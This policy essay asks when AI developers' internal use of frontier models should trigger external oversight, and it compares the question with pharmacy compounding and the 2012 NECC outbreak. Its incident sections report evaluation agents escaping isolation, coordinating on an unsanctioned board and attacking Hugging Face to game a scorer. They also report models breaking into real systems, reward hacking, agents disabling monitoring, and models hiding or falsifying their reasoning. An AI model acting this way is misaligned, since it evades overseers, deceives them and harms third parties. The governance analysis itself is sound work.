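# When internal use of frontier AI by its developers should trigger external oversight

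## Internal deployment and who oversees it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them and usually use a new model for their own coding and research before any customer can use it. Some models may never be released to customers. Internal use is largely subject to self-governance, meaning that developers set the safety rules, apply them and check their own compliance. External oversight is any check by a body the developer does not control, ranging from a regulator that receives a report to one that must give permission first. People drafting rules for internal use have to decide how much use, and what kind, should trigger external oversight.

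### What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment means using a model inside the organisation that developed it, without giving outsiders access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must be operational, meaning that it performs tasks and generates value. This condition distinguishes internal deployment from training, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and from testing, which runs the model only to learn about it. External release differs because it gives customers or the public access. In internal deployment, staff keep and use what the model produces, such as by adding its code to the company's codebase or using its experimental results to design the next experiment.

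Definitions of internal deployment differ in borderline cases, and the differences would matter in a statute. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as internally deployed if staff can access it, even if they rarely use it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also includes some released models, where the company runs a version with stronger capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than the public one. A rule that covered only unreleased models would miss those versions.

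It is harder to identify when internal deployment starts. Suppose a developer has a new coding agent, a model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. In the first week, five engineers give it bugs that their team fixed last year and compare its answers with the team's, which is plainly testing. In week three, they give it live bugs and merge the fixes that pass review. By week five, two hundred engineers use it, it can write to the main codebase, and a team has trained it further on the company's own code. By week eight, it launches experiments overnight and hands parts of the work to other agents. By week twelve, the people who used to repair failed training runs have moved to other jobs, and a day without the agent would stall the research.

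The start of internal deployment could reasonably be dated to week three, when the outputs first went into real work, week five, when the permissions changed, or week twelve, when the company came to depend on the agent. A developer that wanted to delay its obligations could reasonably argue that any of the earlier stages was a trial. Kwon and Casper describe the same gradual shift from experiment to reliance, and point out that one assessed system can also split into several variants, each adapted to a different purpose.

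Something like week twelve has already happened at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), several teams that held office hours to help researchers debug their experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. No launch date marks that change, but an observer with access could have followed the growth in breadth (how many people, teams and systems use the model) and in volume (how much work it does).

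### How internal use differs from external use

The first of three differences that Kwon and Casper find is that safeguards are weaker inside the company. A public model comes with content filters, usage restrictions and training to refuse harmful requests. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies have good reasons to keep such versions, since a model that refuses to answer is hard to test for dangerous knowledge. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's use of a helpful-only version of its Claude Mythos Preview model in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology. However, someone inside the company could also use such a version for harmful requests.

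Models and the people using them also have more access inside the company. Outside customers use a model through an interface that meters and logs their requests. An internal system may read the proprietary codebase, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, and employees may rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools. An employee with the right permissions could use such a system to cause harm deliberately, or could cause harm by accident with a badly written prompt.

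The tasks are also higher-stakes. Kwon and Casper's examples include analysing detailed data on users' behaviour, planning business strategy from confidential information and, most importantly, AI R&D, the research and engineering to build more capable models. Errors or sabotage in AI R&D can pass into the next model, which the public may later use. This is why they place internal deployment upstream of external deployment. Decisions that no outsider sees help determine which products are developed and how soon.

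Kwon and Casper base this comparison on company statements and earlier research. Much of it describes what internal deployment can permit, and it does not measure how often each developer permits it. Practice varies, and developers sometimes restrict internal use. In August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities, OpenAI confined the model to higher-security research environments. The computing power assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent in the following week, though most of the freed computing power went to other models. Internal safeguards can therefore be strict, but under self-governance the developer decides how strict they are.

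Kwon and Casper also argue that internal use is hard for outsiders to see. Once a model is on the market, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it, whatever its developer discloses. Outsiders get no such information about internal use, so a regulator with the legal power to demand a model's code and test results may never use that power because it does not know the model exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, whose sponsors send their protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

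Public information about how developers use their own AI is still incomplete, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed figures on their internal use since January 2026. Almost everything in the next few paragraphs comes from developers, and each company chose what to count and when to publish it. OpenAI supports legally requiring developers to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself.

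### How much work models do inside, and for how long

AI now writes most of the new code at two of the leading developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which Fortune (2026) covered in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. In 2024 Google's figure was a little over a quarter.

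The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up the work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

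OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running agents for about 25 hours for every eight-hour day worked by its human staff, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. Before June, the agents' total hours had been below the staff's. These figures measure running time, and an agent can run for an hour and achieve nothing. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the top researchers' use had reached as much as $23,000 a day by November. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson estimates that the value of this use has recently doubled about every month.

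OpenAI's agents have uneven abilities. Udinmwen reports that they finish 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, its AI agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 agent-hours, using about $18,000 of computation, and designed every experiment themselves. However, humans had chosen the problem and written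 the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

How long developers use a model internally before release is less well documented. Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic was using an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. Even then, Anthropic gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners and had no plan at the time for a general release. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it in March 2023, but development was slower then. For GPT-5, launched in August 2025, the public record shows only that METR, an independent evaluator, had access for three weeks before launch. OpenAI's own staff may have used it for longer.

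With use doubling every month, the volume of work grows about 2.6-fold in six weeks, so an assessment from the first day would describe a much smaller operation than the one running at the end. The periods may also lengthen again. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI R&D, because a release would also help their competitors.

### The forms external oversight can take

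External oversight covers very different burdens. The table runs from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Form | What the developer must do | What the outside body gains |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Identify itself as a developer of frontier models | A list of companies to ask |
| Notification | Send word when a stated event occurs, such as a new model entering internal use | Knowledge that a particular system exists |
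| Periodic reports | Describe uses, risks and safeguards at fixed intervals | A regular picture, in the developer's own words |
| Independent audit | Open records, staff and systems to an outside assessor | A check on whether the reports are true |
| Embedded evaluators | Let outside assessors work inside the company with access close to an employee's | A continuous view, including of changes between reports |
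| Prior approval | Apply, and wait for an answer | The power to refuse before the use begins |

The biggest step is from periodic reports to independent audits, because everything lighter than an audit relies on the developer's word. California and New York already require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that the regulators receive no underlying test data and cannot independently check what they read. Audits and embedded evaluators provide that check, but they expose trade secrets to more people and require assessors who can interpret what they find. On-site nuclear inspectors are the nearest established model for embedded evaluators.

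Prior approval only works if there is a defined point at which the developer must seek it, and the coding agent in the earlier example never passed one. A law could set that point at a concrete step, such as the first write access to the main codebase, or at a set quantity of work.

Who controls the overseer matters more than how elaborate the arrangement looks. Stix and colleagues recommend that each developer set up an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise decisions about internal use. A careful board might catch many problems, but if the developer controls it, it is still self-governance. They also propose that developers share information on internal systems with government agencies, which would be a light form of external oversight.

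### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is the event or measured level at which a duty of external oversight begins. Drafting one means deciding what to measure, at what level the duty starts, and what the duty is. For example, a simple trigger might require a developer to notify a regulator within seven days once a single model has worked 50,000 agent-hours inside the company.

Each part of a trigger can undermine the others. A research organisation of 1,000 people running one model at OpenAI's August ratio would log 24,800 agent-hours every working day and cross the threshold on the third. That might be acceptable if the trigger only required notification, since giving notice takes little effort. If it required prior approval, the same level would stop work at almost every large developer within a week of a model's first use. If a trigger has no stated level, the developer has to choose one.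 This is the case under the California and New York laws, which require a developer to review safeguards when it uses a model "extensively" inside the company but don't define the word.

Kwon and Casper describe a tradeoff in choosing what a law should measure. Criteria based on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or whether it reaches sensitive infrastructure, track the risk well, but the regulator must take the developer's word on whether they are met. A mechanical measure, such as cumulative inference compute (the total computation spent running the model), is easier to verify and harder to game, but it will catch some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones.

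Pharmacy compounding is a useful precedent for overseeing internal AI use. In compounding, a pharmacist mixes or alters a drug, traditionally to fill one patient's prescription. US law exempted compounding from federal drug approval as a small-scale practice, and some firms then outgrew the exemption. Lawmakers had to decide when work left to its practitioners had grown large enough to need federal inspection, and internal AI use now raises the same kind of question.

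## Whether developers can oversee their own use

A rule that ends self-governance at some level of internal use assumes that developers can't be trusted to check themselves beyond it. Some people think developers can be trusted to do so, or that outsiders would do worse. Events in summer 2026 tested several of their arguments.

### The case for self-governance

Developers know their systems better than anyone else. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed during training that Mythos Preview was adding notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. They read this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training rewards without doing the assigned task, and discarded three days of training. In April they froze changes to the company's production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments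 for repair. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both decisions. An inspector reading quarterly summaries would probably have learned of the problems only after the staff had dealt with them.

Giving outsiders access can also expose secrets. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and an evaluator who learns how a company trains its models keeps that knowledge after leaving. Anthropic has been reducing the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to its weights, and embedding outside inspectors would work against that effort.

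Expertise is scarce outside the companies, and outside experts also make mistakes. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Review also takes time. A month's wait for approval holds up a lot of work when a company's use of its models doubles in a month, and some of that work would be safety research or security repairs. Meanwhile, developers in countries without such a rule would continue their work. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that President Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and has vowed not to "stifle" the technology.

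These arguments count mainly against the heavier forms of oversight. The risk of leaks and delays is a good reason to be wary of embedded evaluators and prior approval, but it hardly applies to notification. Developers' superior knowledge is a reason to have them do the checking, but not a reason to let only them see the results. Competition is also a reason to doubt that developers will restrain themselves, because a company that would fall behind its rivals by waiting for a regulator would also fall behind by being cautious on its own. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it wants the industry to adopt, as soon as possible, a verifiable way to coordinate its pace.

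### How companies govern themselves now

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, provides for risk reports and for outside expert review in high-risk cases. The August risk report covers the company's monitoring of its internal coding agents. OpenAI has a comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework, as well as an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board Safety and Security Committee. Each company writes its own policy, judges when its conditions apply and can change its terms.

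Some companies also need a way to check whether their controls work, and an internal audit function gives that job to staff who do not run the controls. Anthropic reported that automated monitors had flagged some of its training environments as flawed, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. An auditor who re-examined a sample of dismissed flags could have caught the mistake. But internal auditors work for the company they audit, and its executives can overrule them.

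The broadest statement of self-governance is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits to four layers of control:

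1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team with the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
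4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

Only the external audit involves anyone from outside the company, and the accord's wording leaves each company to find its own auditor. The reports go to the board, with no mention of a regulator. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though it acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has proposed legislation of his own, told reporters it was only "a start".

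### The attack on Hugging Face

The accord followed a run of failures, the largest at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

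About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and reached five customer datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main driver was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part.

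The dates below come mainly from two accounts of that report: Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to agents using the board and let the evaluation continue |
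| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Agents break into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure; an internal tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |
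| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

The timeline suggests that Hugging Face discovered the attack and that OpenAI later discovered that it was the attacker. This would make two conflicting accounts of who noticed first each partly right. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

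The timeline also weakens the argument that developers should oversee themselves because they know more. OpenAI's staff had relevant information in May and again in June, and nobody stopped the evaluation. Basu mentions a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. An outsider who saw the June alert might have made the same decision as the on-call staff, but would have had less reason to want the evaluation finished.

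### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI then allowed something close to embedded evaluation. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and took no payment from the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

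The investigators revised OpenAI's July explanation of the attack, which was that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. They found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task in the test. The most common purpose in the agents' reasoning was to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Locking up the solutions would have left that motive in place.

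OpenAI controlled the terms, though. The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI and the company's plans to fix the problems. The investigators could not run the prototype that had led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could also redact the report, but Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

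This was a short, invited visit after an incident, which is far less than continuous access. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July its staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and they stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day they had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) made them public on 30 July.

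The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation company had left internet access open, while the instructions told the models that they had none and that everything around them was a simulation. When the models found signs that their targets were real, Opus 4.7 carried on, and Mythos 5 reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model stopped, but it had already broken into one company's application.

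Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it said they reflected both, including the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic's first scan also overlooked some runs. Anthropic came across them in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, which had occurred seven months earlier, in January 2026, and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations in the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything itself.

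### Testing or internal deployment

All of these incidents happened during testing. People were running the models only to measure them, so the models were not internally deployed in Kwon and Casper's sense. A rule limited to internal deployment might therefore have missed every incident, and one that applied only on release would never have covered OpenAI's prototype.

A volume threshold might also have missed the attack. If all 700 agents had worked for the full two and a half days, they would have logged 42,000 agent-hours, less than the 50,000 in the earlier example trigger, and the true figure was lower because the agents joined gradually. OpenAI's other uses of the same models would have added to the count, but only if the rule counted testing.

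There are good reasons to treat testing differently from deployment. Requiring approval before any test would be self-defeating, because developers use tests to find out whether a model is dangerous enough to need approval. A duty to report serious incidents avoids this problem and could cover both testing and deployment. Leaving testing out altogether would repeat a mistake by Anthropic, which built up monitoring of its internal coding agents in the spring and later admitted that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

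Public evidence about internal deployment is thinner. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October 2026 that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that relies on monitoring to govern its own use needs to know that the agents cannot switch that monitoring off.

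### What staff told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some sources said the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written misleading versions of it. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

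OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the start of a recent model's training to allow more security work.

The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article is weak evidence of how common these views are. But if the companies do start keeping their strongest models for internal use, outside oversight that begins at release would never cover those models, including any withheld because they are dangerous.

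### Liability after harm

Courts offer an alternative to oversight in advance. If developers had to pay for the harm they caused, they would have a reason to use their superior knowledge to prevent it, and nobody would need to set a threshold or wait for permission. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is trying a version of this. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and had misled the public about its safeguards. The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance.

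No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has engaged constructively with California Attorney General Bonta's office, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

The suit seeks court orders changing OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for both defendants would total $400,000, about the cost of two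 and a half weeks of computation for one of OpenAI's heaviest users. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The court orders could also cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

Liability has other limits. Victims cannot sue unless they know that someone harmed them, and the organisations that Anthropic contacted did not know. Some of the harms that matter most for internal use, such as a flaw that an agent introduces into the next model, have no obvious victim who could sue. A company also cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns. If a case rests on broken promises, as part of California's does, other developers may respond by promising less.

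Lawsuits make some facts public, and they can penalize carelessness that rule-makers did not foresee. They work better when someone has kept records, so they complement a duty to log and report incidents more than they replace it.

### How far the record goes

In each of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, something outside the developer preceded or prompted the discovery. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and the January case came to light during preparations for METR's review. Both companies acted quickly once they knew. Anthropic paused evaluations and some higher-risk training, and OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. These cases are good evidence that developers can respond well to a known problem, but they do little to show that developers will find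 problems unprompted.

It is much harder to say how often self-governance fails. The public usually doesn't hear about incidents that staff prevent or fail to notice. The six runs in Anthropic's first disclosure were about one in 23,500 of the runs the company reviewed, but that review had missed a set of transcripts. There is also no comparison group of similar developers under external oversight, and the British institute's own incident suggests that outside experts would not have prevented every failure.

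Disclosure also distorts comparisons between companies. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major developers. The public knows most about the developers that searched their records and published what they found, so one that never searched would have a cleaner public record than Anthropic.

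## How pharmacy compounding outgrew its exemption

Pharmacy compounding has a much longer public record than internal AI use. The record includes a decade of inspection reports and letters about the New England Compounding Center (NECC), whose steroid injections infected hundreds of people in 2012. By then federal regulators had been trying for twenty years to settle where compounding ended and drug manufacturing began.

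### Why the states oversaw compounding

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, as amended, requires a company to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug across state lines. According to the Supreme Court's *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the FDA generally left the regulation of compounding to the states for about the first fifty years after the Act passed. State pharmacy boards licensed pharmacists and could revoke their licences.

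Compounding typically served a patient who was allergic to an ingredient in the mass-produced drug, or a child who couldn't swallow pills. A doctor who knew the patient decided that the standard product was unsuitable. The pharmacist then made a small amount of an alternative, so a mistake would usually harm one person.

Federal approval made little sense for such drugs. The Court noted that pharmacists don't earn enough from small-scale compounding to pay for tests of safety and effectiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Compounding* adds that pharmacies could not practicably seek approval for each patient's drug. Small batches, a known patient and the prescriber's judgment took the place of federal review.

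By 1992 the FDA believed that a growing number of pharmacies were manufacturing drugs and calling it compounding. It published a guide listing nine warning signs, including promoting specific drugs, using commercial-scale equipment, selling wholesale and copying drugs already on the market. Pharmacists could still make "very limited quantities" before a prescription arrived, but were not to send "inordinate amounts" out of state.

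### The conditions of section 503A

Congress turned parts of that guide into law in 1997, as section 503A of the Act. It exempted compounded drugs from the federal requirements for new-drug approval, labelling with adequate directions for use, and good manufacturing practice (the quality standards for making and testing drugs). To qualify, compounders had to meet the conditions below, which come from the 1997 text in the FDA's *Section 503A of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*.

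| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prescription | A valid, unsolicited prescription for an identified patient |
| Compounder | A licensed pharmacist in a state-licensed pharmacy or federal facility, or a licensed physician |
| Advance batches | Only "limited quantities", based on past prescriptions from an established patient or prescriber |
| Ingredients | Substances that meet set quality standards, with bulk ingredients from registered manufacturers |
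| Excluded drugs | Nothing withdrawn from the market as unsafe or ineffective, and nothing the FDA has listed as too difficult to compound |
| Copies | No regular or "inordinate" production of what are essentially copies of drugs on the market |
| Out-of-state sales | At most 5 percent of the pharmacy's prescription orders, unless its state has an agreement with the FDA |
| Promotion | No advertising of particular compounded drugs, though a pharmacy may advertise its compounding service |

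Nothing in the list caps a pharmacy's total output. A pharmacy with 100,000 genuine prescriptions from patients in its own state could fill them all. The prescription condition still limited scale, because it tied each dose to a patient, but it only worked if somebody checked that the prescriptions were real.

The exemption was also all or nothing, since the 1997 law had no category between an exempt pharmacy and a conventional manufacturer. According to the FDA, drugs that fall outside the conditions are subject to every rule that applies to conventional manufacturers. A regulator who decided that a large pharmacy no longer qualified would have had to treat it as a drug factory selling unapproved products.

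### The advertising ban in court

A group of compounding pharmacies that had been sending doctors and patients material about particular drugs sued over the promotion condition, arguing that it violated their right to free speech. The government defended the condition as a way to separate small compounders from large manufacturers. A pharmacist who did not advertise particular drugs could sell them without federal approval. Advertising was an indirect measure of scale, but an official could check for it without entering the pharmacy.

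In April 2002 the Supreme Court struck down the advertising ban by five votes to four. Under the Court's test, the government may restrict truthful advertising of a lawful product only if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The majority agreed that the government needed a line between compounding and manufacturing, but thought it could draw one without restricting speech. For example, it could bar pharmacists from using commercial-scale equipment, selling wholesale, or making more drugs in advance than for prescriptions already received. The dissenters worried that advertising would lead patients to ask their doctors for compounded drugs they did not need.

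The majority's alternatives come closer to measuring scale than advertising does. But enforcing them would require inspecting equipment and counting prescriptions, and the FDA had limited access to pharmacy records.

The Court did not decide whether the rest of section 503A was still valid, and the lower courts disagreed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had struck down the whole section in 2001. It reasoned that Congress had offered the exemption only in exchange for the ban. In July 2008 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, kept everything except the restrictions on speech. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA's Authority to Regulate Drug Compounding* describes the split. No appeals court had decided the question for Massachusetts, where NECC operated.

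Once compounders lost the section 503A exemption, the FDA could treat their products as unapproved new drugs, which should have weakened their position. But the FDA relied on guidance, issued in May 2002, about when it would act. Insurance Journal (2012) noted after the outbreak that such guidance binds neither the public nor the agency.

In 2009 FDA officials decided to apply section 503A everywhere except in the Ninth Circuit, and to issue matching guidance there. They planned to publish the guidance by December 2011, then hoped to clear it by September 2012. These dates come from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *A Continuing Investigation into the Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2015), the transcript of an April 2013 hearing. The guidance was still unfinished when the fungal meningitis outbreak began.

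### The outbreak of 2012

The first confirmed case was in Tennessee, on 18 September 2012. Within a week the state's health department was investigating six patients with fungal meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. All six had received spinal injections at the same Nashville clinic. The drug was methylprednisolone acetate, a steroid made by NECC. On 25 September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told the FDA that it suspected three lots of the drug.

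NECC recalled those lots the next day. *The Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2012), a House Energy and Commerce Committee staff memo, reports that NECC had by then shipped 17,676 doses to customers in 23 states, and that more than 14,000 patients had received an injection that might contain fungus. The lots averaged nearly 5,900 doses each, even though NECC's exemption was based on mixing drugs for individual patients.

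State and federal investigators arrived on 26 September to find employees cleaning the sterile areas. One bin held 321 vials, of which 83 contained greenish-black matter and 17 contained white filaments. The FDA tested 50 of these vials and found microbes in every one. NECC had shipped two of the three lots before its sterility results came back, and it could not show that its sterilising equipment worked. Since January, it had been finding bacteria and mould in its clean rooms above the levels that required it to act, but it had not investigated.

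The toll kept rising long after the recall. By 9 November 2012, the CDC had counted 438 cases and 32 deaths in 19 states. CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Meningitis and Other Infections* (2015) gives the final count, from October 2015, as 753 cases and 64 deaths in 20 states. About one in twenty exposed patients fell ill.

Both final figures may be too high. One of the last two cases was a patient who developed meningitis 26 months after an injection, and McCotter, Smith and colleagues say in *Notes from the Field* that it is unclear whether the injection was the cause. They also describe a follow-up study of 455 patients, 35 of whom had died within a year of diagnosis. The infection accounted for 24 of those deaths, so it may have killed somewhat fewer than 64 people in total.

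### Ten years of warnings

The FDA first inspected NECC in April 2002, after reports that patients had reacted badly to another of its steroid injections. The firm had eight employees. Its owner and chief pharmacist, Barry Cadden, told the inspectors that it filled only prescriptions for specific patients. He cooperated on the first day, but on the second he refused to hand over more records unless the inspectors named the lot they were investigating. FDA headquarters had told them not to. The law did not require a retail pharmacy to hand over its records, and the inspectors left without resolving the matter.

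Inspectors returned in October to ask about methylprednisolone acetate, the drug behind the later outbreak. Two patients in Rochester, New York, had gone to hospital with meningitis-like symptoms after receiving it. Cadden had recalled the product in August and had retested one of the 500 to 600 vials returned. The FDA found bacteria in 4 of 14 vials from a different lot. NECC had roughly doubled its floor space since April and planned to sell in all fifty states.

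On 5 February 2003, FDA officials met the Massachusetts pharmacy board to decide whether NECC was a compounder or a manufacturer. They knew that two people had died a few months earlier in an outbreak of fungal meningitis caused by the same drug, made by a compounding pharmacy in South Carolina. They decided that the findings so far suggested NECC was a compounder and that the state should take the lead. The FDA's main investigator and her supervisor had recommended barring the firm from manufacturing until it could make its products reliably, and asking a court to stop it if Massachusetts would not act.

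Cadden used this classification in May 2003, when he wrote to the FDA that NECC was not subject to good manufacturing practice, "since we are a compounding pharmacy, not a manufacturer".

The state moved slowly. In autumn 2004 its board proposed a formal reprimand and three years' probation. NECC's lawyer replied that a sanction could put the firm out of business because it would affect the firm's 42 licences in other states. The board first refused to soften the terms, but in January 2006 it agreed to a one-year probation that would not take effect if an outside evaluator's inspections went well.

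The evaluator found many significant gaps that month. By April it saw great improvement, but said NECC still needed to redesign the room where it made sterile drugs. Cadden answered that the room had never been meant as a certified clean room, and he had its ventilation improved. The board then declared the agreement fulfilled. It apparently never gave the evaluator's report to the FDA. Cadden later told the FDA that the review was an independent expert's confirmation that NECC met the standards.

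The FDA sent NECC a warning letter on 4 December 2006, more than two years after starting the inspection that led to it. The agency accused NECC of copying drugs already on the market, promoting a standard anaesthetic cream, splitting single-use vials of the cancer drug Avastin into syringes, and telling doctors' offices that they could write prescriptions in a staff member's name. It threatened to seize the firm's products or seek a court order.

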